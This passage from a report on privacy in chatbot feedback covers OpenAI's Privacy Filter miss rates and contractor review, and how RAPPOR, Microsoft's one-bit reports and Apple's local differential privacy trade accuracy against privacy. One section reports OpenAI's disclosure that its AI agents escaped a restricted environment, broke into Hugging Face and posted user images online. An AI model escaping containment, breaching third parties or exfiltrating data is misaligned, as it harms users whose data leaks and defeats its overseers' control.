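| Short examples with a clue before the detail ("my home landline number:") | 86% |
| The same details with no clue | 58% |
| Details with the digits spelled out as words | 67% |

Even a filter that catches 98% of identifying words can leave some in many conversations. If a conversation contains ten such words and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, it has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of catching all ten. About 18% of such conversations would therefore keep at least one identifying word, compared with about nine in ten if the filter caught only 80% of them. Misses probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but a company that processes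 millions of chats would still let many details through.

The 80% also partly reflects odd kinds of account numbers in the medical and legal collection, which the filter had not learned to recognize. The result improved greatly once OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the collection's training examples. OpenAI uses a tuned version on its own data, and that version may well do better than the public one.

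The filter protects some people less well than others. OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions, so people whose names are rare in the training data are more likely to remain identifiable. When a clue came before the detail, the filter found 96% of the identifying material in English but only about 72% in Turkish and Indonesian. The filter is also more likely to miss a detail the further it is from the text that explains it. For example, a user might write that "marigold" will stand for an account number and give the number much later.

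OpenAI states that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymization and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. That lets outsiders judge the public version, but they know much less about what companies do to their own training data. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, told *Good Morning America* that there is "very little transparency" about what companies remove and how (ABC News, *AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026).

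### The people who read the chats

The contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily read conversations after the filter has processed them. According to Cox, they summarize what they think the user wants before they rate ChatGPT's replies. They have instructions to escalate anything that contains personal information, which suggests that the filter misses some. In some of the prompts, users ask ChatGPT to keep what follows private.

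Contractors sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for. It can include where the person lives, which undoes part of the benefit of hiding the username. Dana Reyes's question about ibuprofen may not reveal which town Dana lives in, but a summary of earlier chats could.

Anthropic promises not to combine a user's feedback with their other conversations. It also leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Both limits reduce what a reviewer could piece together from a rated conversation, even if the filter misses something.

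Cox's report is about ChatGPT conversations in general, so it doesn't show how often contractors read the ones users have rated. The contractors produce their own ratings, so they may grade the chatbot's replies even if the user never rates any.

### The leaked images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting websites. The company had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, when some of them escaped a restricted environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model.

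The ChatGPT user images that OpenAI agents posted online were training data from users who had not opted out, as Mills reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026). According to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, the agents could reach the images because OpenAI uses anonymized user data for part of its training. Oreskovic also concluded, in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (2026), that the agents had apparently taken the images from the company's training data.

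*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the agents also sent out other training and test data, though OpenAI says the vast majority did not come from users. The links to the images were not publicly listed, and hosting companies have removed most of them at OpenAI's request. The total could still rise, because OpenAI is working backward through its records month by month. It says the leaks happened before it added new safeguards, including tests of whether agents can get data out and closer monitoring of agents.

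OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people. None of these reports connects the images to ratings. But a user who had opted out and then rated a reply might have allowed OpenAI to train on that conversation, including any pictures in it.

Companies' rules about who may see conversations mostly concern employees and contractors, but this leak came from software that had access to the training data and the internet at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. This scrubbing would have helped little, since the public version of the filter works only on text and could not blur a face or the letterhead in a photographed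 document.

OpenAI also says it cannot link the images to anyone's account. This makes it harder for a stranger who finds an image to learn whose it was, but it also means OpenAI cannot tell which account to notify.

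## What did large-scale private telemetry show about lost accuracy?

Telemetry is the automatic reporting of how people use software, such as which features they open and which settings they change. In the 2010s Google and Microsoft began using local DP to collect some of this data from millions of devices. It worked well for common values and poorly for rare ones. Google has since abandoned its system.

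### How RAPPOR worked

Malicious software sometimes changes a browser's homepage without the user's permission. Google needed to know which homepages were common in Chrome to find the sites responsible, but a homepage can reveal where someone works or what illness they have. Google announced on the Chromium Blog (2014) that it was testing RAPPOR, a system that would let it gather these statistics from noisy reports without unique identifiers.

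Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, explain how the browser turns an address into a report. With the settings Google used for homepages, it works like this:

1. Chrome makes a row of 128 zeros. Two hash functions, which are formulas that turn text into a seemingly random number, each use the address to pick a position in the row, and Chrome puts a one there. The result is called a Bloom filter.
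2. Chrome adds permanent noise. At each position it keeps the true bit with probability 0.25 and otherwise replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss. It stores this noisy row and reuses it for every report about the same homepage.
3. Chrome adds fresh noise to each report. Where the stored row has a one, it sends a one with probability 0.75. Where the stored row has a zero, it sends a one with probability 0.5.

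Memoization, which means storing a noisy answer and reusing it, prevents an observer from averaging away the noise across repeated reports. An observer who collects unlimited reports can eventually work out the stored answer, but that answer is still noisy.

Chrome adds the fresh noise because the stored row's 128 random-looking bits, if sent unchanged, would identify the browser almost as well as a serial number would.

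With h hash functions and a probability f of replacing each bit, the privacy loss over any number of reports about one homepage is at most

ε = 2h · ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

For homepages, h was 2 and f was 0.75, so this limit was about 2.0. The fresh noise lowered it to 0.53 for a single report. The limit covers one value on one device, so a user who has several computers or keeps changing their homepage can reveal more.

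Google can't read an address from a single report, so it adds up the 1s at each position across reports and corrects the totals for the known noise, much as in the thumbs-up example with 1,000 users. It then takes a list of candidate addresses, works out which positions each would set to 1, and uses regression to find the mix of addresses that best explains the totals. Two addresses can set the same positions by chance, so RAPPOR divides browsers into groups that use different hash functions.

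Google can therefore find only addresses that are on the list. It can add candidates later and rerun the analysis on old reports, but it can't detect a new malicious site, even a popular one, until somebody suggests its address.

### Why rare values disappear

Local noise in a count grows with the square root of the number of reports. If each of n devices sends its true bit with probability 0.75 and the flipped bit otherwise, each report has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The reports are independent, so their variances add up to 0.1875n, and the total has a standard deviation of √(0.1875n), or about 0.43√n. Correcting for the flips means dividing by 0.5, which doubles the error to about 0.87√n. This formula gives the earlier figures of 27 for 1,000 users and nearly 900 for a million.

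In central DP, the trusted party adds noise only once, to the total. One person can change the total by at most 1, so the noise only has to make neighboring totals, such as 600 and 601, hard to tell apart. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Shifting this curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the most that DP allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.3 when ε is ln 3, regardless of the number of users.

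Under local DP, a value held by a share s of users produces only sn true reports, and these have to stand out from noise that is proportional to √n. In the simplest version of RAPPOR at ε = ln 3, the noise in each count is about 2√n. With thousands of candidates to test, some would pass a loose threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be several times the noise. Erlingsson and colleagues give a rule of thumb that amounts to requiring about 10√n users. Setting sn equal to 10√n gives

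n = 100 / s²

A value that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many reports.

| Share of users with the value | Reports needed | Users who have the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 billion | 1 million |

At one report per person, the last row would require more people than there are on Earth. All the rows are also best cases, because they assume that the values are about equally common and leave out the Bloom filter, which makes RAPPOR significantly less efficient, according to Erlingsson and colleagues.

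### What RAPPOR found

Erlingsson and colleagues first tried RAPPOR on simulated data. They used its simplest version to recover a bell curve at ε = ln 3. The result was too noisy to use with 10,000 reports, began to show the curve's shape at 100,000, and was very close to the truth at a million.

They then collected 186,792 reports of which programs were running on 10,133 Windows computers, about 18 reports per computer. They were looking especially for a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM. The analysis identified ten programs, nine of them common Windows tasks that probably run on almost every machine. The tenth was BADAPPLE.COM, which appeared in an estimated 4,860 reports. The standard error was 1,212, so the true number was probably between 2,500 and 7,200.

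Detecting BADAPPLE.COM was a success, but the program was easy to find because it was so widespread. The team had expected to detect only programs that made up at least 1.5% of reports, or about 2,800 reports. If each computer reported a given program once, a malicious program could be on a quarter of the computers and still go undetected.

The Chrome study was much larger, with about 14 million users who had agreed to send usage statistics taking part each day. Of 8,616 candidate homepage domains, at most 43 (fewer than 0.5%) could be distinguished from the noise, but together they accounted for about 85% of homepages. Google found 31 domains it had not expected, which it could then investigate as possible hijackers.

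Erlingsson and colleagues estimate that RAPPOR could detect a domain once 0.1% of users, or about 14,000, had it as their homepage. That seems too optimistic for one day's reports. The formula that reproduces the standard error in the Windows test gives a standard error of about 21,000 users here, so a domain with 14,000 users couldn't be distinguished from noise. A detectable domain would probably need closer to 70,000 users, or 0.5%. Pooling many days of reports could lower the threshold to not much more than 0.1%, because the fresh noise averages out, but the permanent noise would remain.

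Engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, could also ask the privacy and RAPPOR teams for approval to use a less noisy RAPPOR setting, which kept 75% of the true bits instead of 25%. By the same formulas, this setting would cut the standard error to about a sixth of that in the homepage study. It would also raise the limit on lifetime privacy loss from 2.0 to 7.8, assuming two hash functions.

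### Microsoft's one-bit reports

Microsoft wanted to know how long people spend in each app on average. In 2017 it began collecting this in Windows 10 with a method that sends a single bit per app. If a user has spent x seconds in the app out of a possible m, the device sends a one with probability

P(1) = 1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

and otherwise sends a zero. At ε = 1, the probability rises in a straight line from 27% for someone who never opened the app to 73% for someone who used it the whole time. Either answer could therefore come from anyone.

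To estimate the average across n users, Microsoft reverses the formula:

estimated mean = (m/n) · Σ [bᵢ(e^ε + 1) − 1] / (e^ε − 1)

where bᵢ is the bit from user i. Suppose Microsoft asks about a six-hour period and 30% of devices send a one. If nobody had used the app, about 26.9% would have done so. The extra 3.1 points are 6.7% of the distance from 26.9% to 73.1%, so the average use is 6.7% of six hours, or about 24 minutes.

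Ding and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

(m/√(2n)) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(ln(2/δ))

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, not the privacy parameter. For a six-hour period, a million users and ε = 1, the estimate is within about 64 seconds of the truth 95% of the time. With 10,000 users, the bound is more than ten minutes.

An error of a minute hardly matters for a popular web browser. But if one user in 1,000 spends an hour in a specialist app and the others don't use it, the average across all users is 3.6 seconds, which Microsoft could not distinguish from zero. RAPPOR misses rare homepages for the same reason.

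### When the answer changes every day

Microsoft collects these bits every six hours, so it also needs memoization. But RAPPOR's version relies on the true value staying the same, as a homepage usually does. The time someone spends in an email app might be 47 minutes one day and 52 the next. If the device stored a separate noisy answer for every possible number of seconds, it would use a different one almost every day. The noise in those answers would average out, and Microsoft could learn roughly how much the person uses email.

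Rounding helps because 47 and 52 minutes can then share one stored answer. But rounding everyone's values in the same way can badly distort the average. If devices rounded each value to the middle of a two-hour block, and everyone used an app for one minute, Microsoft would conclude that they had all used it for an hour.

Ding and colleagues solve this by having each device choose its own rounding point at random and keep it. In the coarsest version, use over a six-hour period is rounded to either zero or six hours. A device with two hours of use has a one-third chance of drawing a point that rounds it up to six and a two-thirds chance of drawing one that rounds it down to zero. The average over many such devices is still two hours, and they prove that the error bound does not get worse, however coarse the rounding.

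Each device stores one noisy bit for zero and one for six hours, and rounds the user's time in the app to one of those two values. If that time rises from 120 to 130 minutes, the rounded value changes only if the device's rounding point lies between the two, a probability of 10/360, or about 3%. In Ding and colleagues' data on 3 million users over 31 days, more than 2 million users of each app they studied kept the same rounded value throughout.

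The protection is still weaker than for a single report. When a device's bit changes, Microsoft knows for certain that the user's behavior has changed, although not what it was before or after. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoization therefore violates strict DP. To make the moment of change harder to detect, Windows flips each stored bit with probability 0.2 before sending it. This raises the error bound by two-thirds, from 64 seconds to about 107. Between 1% and 5% of users also had a pattern of changes shared by at most one other person. Microsoft could single them out as irregular users, even if it could not tell what they were doing.

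### Google's verdict on RAPPOR

*PROCHLO* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports on Google's three years of experience with RAPPOR. Dozens of engineers had used it for hundreds of purposes, and it had processed up to billions of reports a day. In a substantial fraction of cases, the engineers got no useful signal because of the noise and the difficulty of setting up the measurements and interpreting the results.

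RAPPOR can reportedly miss a signal shared by as many as a million people when it collects a billion reports. The rule of thumb of 10√n gives about 316,000 for the simplest version under ideal conditions, so a million is plausible for the system Google actually ran.

Combinations of values are even harder to measure. For example, a developer who wants to know which of 1,000 apps use which of 100 system functions has 100,000 possible pairs to check. Bittau and colleagues estimate that getting a clear signal for each pair would take reports from a trillion people. If each report openly named the function and hid only the app, 100 million reports per function would be enough to find the top 1,000 apps, but this would expose some of the information that was meant to be private.

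The noise also prevented engineers from exploring the data. Engineers normally investigate a strange total by opening a few records, but a RAPPOR record is a row of mostly random bits, so reading it would not explain the total. Some users of test versions of Chrome had agreed to send fuller reports, but these came through a separate system, and engineers could not easily match them to the noisy ones.

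Bittau and colleagues had a reason to emphasize RAPPOR's faults because they were presenting a replacement, Prochlo. They also don't say what share of measurements failed. But some of them had built RAPPOR, and most of the problems they describe follow from the mathematics.

Experiments comparing RAPPOR with Prochlo also showed a large loss of accuracy. In one test, the goal was to recover as many different words as possible from samples of 10,000 to 10 million words of online discussions. At a similar ε, RAPPOR found less than 5% as many words as Prochlo, which needs far less noise because it sends reports through an intermediary that mixes them. In another test, the goal was to find web pages that request access to a user's location or microphone, or permission to send notifications. RAPPOR found a few dozen pages at most, and Prochlo found several orders of magnitude more.

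Bittau and colleagues still think local noise can work for RAPPOR's original purpose, tracking common, incorrect software settings. A hijacked homepage is an almost ideal case because malicious software sets the same address on many computers.

### What replaced these systems

Chrome moved at least some of its measurements to UKM (URL-keyed metrics), a system that records data by web address. In the Chromium code change *Log RAPPOR for the opener URL*, an engineer wrote that UKM might not be ready for some time and that RAPPOR might offer "decent insight" in the meantime. Kochi's *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (2018) then stopped using RAPPOR to measure two outdated web features because Chrome was using UKM for them instead. Chromium's *Remove Safebrowsing Rappor support* also removed RAPPOR from Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites.

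*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, now describes RAPPOR as deprecated. Most of Google's other projects on that list, including its statistics on searches and people's movements, add noise centrally. Accuracy isn't mentioned as a reason in the list, but these entries fit the complaints in the Prochlo paper.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft still uses its system. Microsoft (2020) was still describing its use of differential privacy in Windows three years after the launch, and Ted lists the app-usage system as current. But Windows also collects much more exact data. According to Microsoft's *Optional diagnostic data for Windows 11 and Windows 10*, if users agree to send optional data, Windows may report when they open each app and how long they use it, along with a device ID. The same category includes likes, dislikes and ratings. *Diagnostics,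 feedback, and privacy in Windows* says Microsoft stores diagnostic data with identifiers that can help it recognize an individual user. Neither page mentions differential privacy. Microsoft may still collect the noisy reports too, but it can use the exact data to answer the same questions and many more.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2026) describes a recent research project in which Microsoft added the noise centrally. Microsoft used records of app use on Windows computers in the US from October 2022 to March 2023 to estimate digital skills in each zip code. It added noise to the records only when it analyzed them, for a total ε of 4.1.

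Local noise would have made this project's counts too inaccurate to use. Each set of counts had an ε of only 0.05. Central noise at that level typically changes a count by about 28, which is small in a zip code with 10,000 computers. Randomized response at the same ε would change it by about 2,000. Central noise required Microsoft to hold the true records.

### What this means for conversations

Local noise works when many people give the same few answers and the collector knows the possible answers in advance. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down meets both conditions, as does a short menu of reasons for a thumbs-down, such as "wrong", "too long" or "refused to answer". At ε = ln 3, a million reports would be enough to detect a reason given in 1% of them. But a million reports is a lot when people react as rarely as they do to Meta's assistant, where about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

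Free text meets neither condition. Even if one user in 10,000 typed exactly the same question about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure drug, which is far more than is likely, the developer would need 10 billion reports to detect it and would need to have that exact sentence on its list of candidates. Most long messages are probably unique, so the developer couldn't detect them with any number of users.

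Training a reward model is harder still, because it has to connect the text with the rating. That multiplies the possible values, as pairing apps with system functions did for Google. The developer would also be unable to check what the model had learned. People at Meta discovered by reading the replies that their assistant was saying goodbye too early, and RAPPOR reports would not have contained readable replies.

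## Were the privacy budgets in deployed telemetry too generous?

A company that finds its statistics too noisy can add less noise. Apple began collecting usage data with local DP in 2016 and later published ε values of 2 to 8 per report. Many researchers think ε should stay below about 1.1. Apple's devices also send new reports every day, so the protection depends heavily on whether anyone links reports from the same person, which Apple says it does not do.

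### How Apple's reports work

Apple uses the reports to learn which emoji are popular, which new words people type, and on which websites people want videos to play with sound. Devices send nothing unless the user has agreed to share analytics. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the main method is Count Mean Sketch. For an emoji, it works like this:

1. The device picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random and uses it to turn the emoji into a position between 1 and 1,024.
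2. It makes a row of 1,024 bits with a one at that position and zeros everywhere else (a "one-hot vector").
3. It flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)).
4. It sends Apple the noisy row and the number of the hash function.

For emoji, ε is 4, so each bit has a 12% chance of flipping. Apple receives a row with about 123 ones, and there is an 88% chance that the true position is among them.

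The exponent is ε/2 because the rows for two different emoji differ in at most two places. Each can change the probability of a given report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they can change it by a factor of at most e^ε.

To count a particular emoji, Apple finds the position each report's hash function assigns to it, counts the reports that have a 1 there, and corrects for the flipped bits. Two or three of the 2,600 emoji share each position, but different reports use different hash functions, so these collisions average out.

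New words are harder because Apple doesn't know which strings to look for, and the roughly 141 trillion possible ten-letter strings are far too many to test. So the device sends a second noisy report, which contains two letters of the word and a tag from 0 to 255 calculated from the whole word. Apple finds the common pairs of letters, joins the ones with matching tags and tests only the resulting words. Unlike RAPPOR, this method doesn't need a ready-made list of candidates, but it gives less privacy because the word has an ε of 2 and the fragment an ε of 6, for a total of 8.

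The method found slang such as "wyd" and "bruh". It also found "lov" and "kno", and Apple concluded from these that people were accidentally tapping the suggestion bar before typing the last letter.

### Taking macOS apart

Apple did not publish any ε values when it announced the system in June 2016. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software. Korolova had helped design RAPPOR.

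The team decompiled Apple's code, ran it in a debugger and read the files it produced. When they typed an emoji or an unfamiliar word in the Notes app, the Mac added a noisy record to a database. Every 18 hours, the Mac wrote some of these records into a report for Apple. Configuration files set the ε of each record and how many records the Mac could send per day. The team changed some of these settings to check that they did what their names suggested.

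| Data | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links (links to a page inside an app) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 16 |

Deep links did not seem to work yet in that version of macOS, so the real total on a Mac was 6. They worked on iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, but the phone could send only one new word a day, so the total was 14.

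The figure for new words may be too low. Tang and colleagues found that the Mac flipped bits with probability 1/(1 + e²). In the formula Apple later published, that rate corresponds to ε = 4, and the report files also listed an epsilon of 4 for new words. If the older software used the same kind of row, new words would account for a daily epsilon of 8, and the daily total would be 20.

The daily renewal matters more than the exact total. Each record the Mac sent used up part of an allowance, but the allowance grew again the next day, so if someone used emoji every day for t days, their total ε would be t, with no upper limit. Unused allowance also carried over. If a user went 20 days without emoji and then typed two in each of ten languages, the Mac could send ten records in the next report and ten more in the one after that.

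Over a year, the privacy budget for the four kinds of data could add up to 16 × 365, or 5,840, and the privacy guarantee becomes meaningless long before that. Apple's devices don't reuse a stored noisy answer as RAPPOR did, so the noise averages out over repeated reports.

Apple could also raise the limits without telling anyone. Tang and colleagues found that the daily total ε had grown by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11. Emoji added 19, going from one record at ε = 1 to as many as ten at ε = 2, and new reports about websites visited in Safari added 10.

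Some information leaked with no noise added. The reports included the feature and keyboard language that had produced each record. The Mac also recorded only words its owner had not typed before, so someone with access to the database could type a word and check whether it was recorded to learn if the owner had ever used it.

Tang and colleagues still praised Apple for using local DP at all and for its safeguards, such as a maximum ε of 2 per record built into the code. They asked Apple to publish its algorithms and the rate at which users lose privacy, let users adjust that rate, and set sensible default limits for each day and for the lifetime of a device.

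### The values Apple published

Apple soon met part of the first demand. It had released a short overview of the system by November 3, 2017, when The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* (2017) drew attention to the overview, and the technical paper followed in December. The table compares that paper with a version of the overview, Apple's *Differential Privacy*, that was on the company's Russian website in February 2022. The last column is the higher ε multiplied by the daily limit, and it matches the daily values in Ted's list of deployments.

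| Data | ε per report, overview | ε per report, paper | Reports per day | Highest ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Video autoplay in Safari | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Search suggestions | 4 | (not given) | 2 | 8 |
| Websites that drain batteries | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Types of health data | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who used every feature up to its limit could have a daily total of 54, or 38 by the overview's values.

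The versions also give different formulas for the noise. The chance of flipping a bit is 1/(1 + e^ε) in the Russian copy, but 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) in both Apple's Japanese copy and the paper. At ε = 4, the first formula gives 1.8% and the second 12%. The Russian formula at ε = 4 produces the same noise as the paper's formula at ε = 8, so the two documents may describe the same noise for autoplay in different ways. But the emoji setting is 4 in both, so there the formulas give different amounts of noise. Anyone who wanted to know how much noise their phone added would still have had to inspect the software.

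Apple says it chose each ε according to how private the data is. It gave the smallest value to types of health data, since a person who tracks blood glucose may have diabetes. But it gave one of the largest to autoplay data, which includes the names of websites, and those can reveal an illness too.

The other two demands remained mostly unmet. Users can view the noisy reports on their devices and turn off the analytics setting, but the overview describes no way to choose a smaller ε. It specifies daily limits but no limit over the lifetime of a device.

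### Apple's reply and the problem of trust

Apple disputed Tang and colleagues' findings and said the system protected users far better than they had acknowledged. Its main argument is that nobody can combine a person's reports without knowing which ones are theirs. Devices send no identifier. Apple discards the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) when a report arrives, then removes the time of arrival, separates the reports by type and shuffles them. According to the technical paper, Apple then can't tell whether two emoji reports came from the same user. It keeps the data for at most 18 months.

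If Apple does all this, renewing the privacy budget each day does little harm, because a thief who broke into the store would find noisy reports with no names and no way to group them by user.

But local DP is supposed to protect people even if the collector is dishonest, and users can't check what Apple does with an IP address. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) points out that a company could discard the link for years and then start keeping it for one person of interest. A court order or a rogue engineer could have the same effect. Only reports that Apple had already separated would stay safe.

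Gadotti and colleagues add that if Apple can be trusted to remove every identifier, it hardly needs the noise, because it could collect the true records and remove the identifiers from those. That seems right for emoji but less convincing for new words, since an unusual surname or a project's code name can identify someone without an account number. The noise therefore still gives a single report some protection, though it was meant to provide all of it. Access Now, a digital rights group, complains more broadly that Apple's system "takes some liberties" that undermine its claim to collect data using differential privacy.

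### What linked reports could reveal

Gadotti and colleagues set up a game to test how much the noise would protect people if someone did link their reports. A simulated user picks emoji or websites according to fixed habits, and the device adds Apple's noise to each pick. The attacker sorts the emoji or websites they care about into groups, called pools, and receives all of the user's noisy reports. The attacker wins by correctly guessing which pool the user picks from most.

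For each pool, the attacker calculates how probable the whole set of reports would be if that pool were the favorite, then chooses the pool that fits best. They don't need to work out what any single report originally contained. The same calculation shows how confident they should be in the choice. The attack works better if they know which emoji are popular in general, and the company collecting the reports would know this because it collects them to find that out.

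In one test, the pools were the six skin-tone settings for emoji, which might hint at a person's race. Each pool held 228 emoji, and ε was 4. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. An attacker who knew the general popularity of emoji and made a guess for every user was right 29% of the time after seven reports and 64% after 180. An attacker without that knowledge was right 19% of the time after seven reports and 31% after 180.

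In the other test, the pools were five groups of news websites, 60 sites in all, arranged from politically left to right, and ε was 8. Gadotti and colleagues ran both tests on 150,000 simulated users. The table shows the attacker's average accuracy across all possible cutoffs, from guessing about everyone to guessing only about the users it was most sure of. It also shows how well the attacker would do with the true data.

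| Reports per user | Skin tone, with noise | Skin tone, true data | News, with noise | News, true data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 86% | 74% | 87% |
| 30 | 61% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| 90 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 180 | 88% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The noise gave real protection to someone who had sent a week of emoji reports, but very little to someone who had sent a month of reports about news sites. The news reports had a larger ε and much smaller pools, of about 12 sites each, which left less uncertainty about what a report meant. Sending 180 reports takes six months at one a day, but Apple's overview allows two autoplay reports a day, so it could take only three months.

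The risk was highest for people with strong and consistent habits. After 90 reports, the attacker correctly guessed the politics of 91% of users who spent a fifth of their visits on news sites and strongly favored one group. The figure was 40% for users who read the news just as often but from varied sources, and 25%, barely better than chance, for those who rarely visited news sites. The attacker's confidence scores were also accurate, so the attacker could pick out the vulnerable users. With 90 emoji reports, the attacker made no mistakes about the 5% of users they were surest of.

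These simulated users' habits may have varied much more than real people's, so Gadotti and colleagues repeated the skin-tone test with emoji from real Twitter accounts. They included only people who had used at least one emoji that comes in several skin tones. For the fifth of users the attacker was surest about, the guesses were right 61% of the time after seven reports and 82.5% after 180. The attacker reached 95% only by limiting its guesses to the tenth of users it was surest about.

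The news test has no such check against real browsing. It also assumes the device might report any visit, whereas Apple collects a website's name for autoplay only if the user's response to a video reveals a preference, so real news habits might take longer to detect. The result still matters for ratings, because a company that collected noisy ratings with topic labels could sort the topics into pools in the same way.

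### When stored noise identifies a device

RAPPOR's stored answers keep the noise from averaging out, but Moni Naor and Neil Vexler showed in *Can Two Walk Together* (2020) that the stored noise can make a device trackable. They compare the probability that a set of reports came from one device with the probability that it came from two devices with the same true value. If the first can be much larger than the second, a collector can use the noise to recognize the device. By this measure, RAPPOR is trackable at the settings its designers published.

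For example, suppose that under the homepage settings Google received 100 reports from a laptop on a home network and 100 from a laptop on an office network, about the same homepage and with the same hash functions. Averaging each set would remove most of the fresh noise and expose the laptop's stored row of 128 bits. The two rows would match in about 127 places if both sets came from the same laptop, but in only about 68 if they came from different laptops, because each laptop would have drawn its own permanent noise.

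RAPPOR's ε guarantees only that Google would not know the homepage for certain. Google could still follow the laptop from home to office without any identifier. A single stored bit, such as a noisy thumbs-up, is much less distinctive because a large share of devices would store the same one, but dozens of stored bits could form a recognizable pattern.

A company could avoid both problems by limiting the total number of reports it accepts from each device. Gadotti and colleagues note that this would make the statistics less accurate and could prevent the company from tracking changes in taste.

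### The case for larger values

ε is a worst-case limit, and a typical report reveals less. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a report is about a particular emoji, and the row has a one at that emoji's position. The observer's odds would rise by the full factor of e^ε only if every alternative emoji had a zero at its position. In practice, the alternatives are spread across the row and many have ones too, so the odds rise by a factor of only about e^(ε/2).

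Larger values also make the counts much more accurate. The table uses the error formula in Apple's paper for a million reports. It assumes a count must be five times its typical error to stand out, which is about as strict as the rule of thumb for RAPPOR.

| ε | Typical error in a count | Rarest value that stands out | A 1% suspicion typically rises to | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,980 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
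| 2 | 960 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 4 | 430 | 0.2% | 7% | 36% |
| 8 | 140 | 0.07% | 36% | 97% |

Apple would need about 21 times as many reports at ε = 1 to match the accuracy of ε = 4. A single report leaves an observer with a weak suspicion at ε = 4 but can give them a strong one at ε = 8.

The accuracy Apple needed depended on what it was measuring. An emoji that appears in 5% of reports would stand out easily at ε = 1, so a list of the most popular emoji did not require ε = 4. Comparing keyboards in different languages is harder, because languages with fewer users presumably produce far fewer reports. New words probably needed the extra accuracy most, because even a popular one makes up a tiny share of what people type.

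Some experimental evidence supports larger values. Gadotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, who applied randomized response to US census data and found good protection at ε as high as 4.8. In that test, the attacker saw one noisy answer and tried to recover the original. Guessing a general preference from months of answers is easier, so the result supports Apple's values only if each user's reports remain unlinked.

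Mixing reports from many people strengthens the privacy guarantee against anyone who sees only the mixed batch. Google's keyboard app finds new words with a local ε of 10, and Ted lists the corresponding central guarantee as ε = 0.32, with a tiny δ. Apple shuffles its reports too, and Ted expects that accounting for the shuffling would improve Apple's figures. But Apple does its own shuffling, so the improvement does not protect users from Apple.

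Apple's privacy budgets therefore seem strict enough to protect users from outsiders who see only its totals, and probably from a thief who steals the separated reports, but they are too generous to protect users from Apple itself.

### A public register of budgets

Companies have chosen very different values of ε. In Ted's list, a Microsoft dataset on broadband coverage uses 0.2 per user, while Microsoft's reports of app use in Windows use 1.672 every six hours. A LinkedIn tool for advertisers uses 34.9 per user per analyst per month, and Google has reported a value "in the hundreds" for a text-selection feature on Android. These numbers cover different units and kinds of noise, so the smallest is not necessarily the safest. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose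 too little about them.

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an Epsilon Registry, where organizations would publish their settings and learn from one another's. Such a registry now exists. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype with 21 deployments, which was tested with 16 people who had made or evaluated differential privacy systems. The participants viewed deployments more favorably when they came with more detail, which gives companies a reason to disclose more. They also worried that new entries could attract regulators' attention, and that popular but poor choices might become the standard.

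The live version opened in September 2025 on the website of OpenDP, which develops free software for differential privacy. The registry's entries include Apple and Microsoft, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. That same month, *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) host it. Howarth's slides from February 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, give a planned launch of around August for NIST's version.

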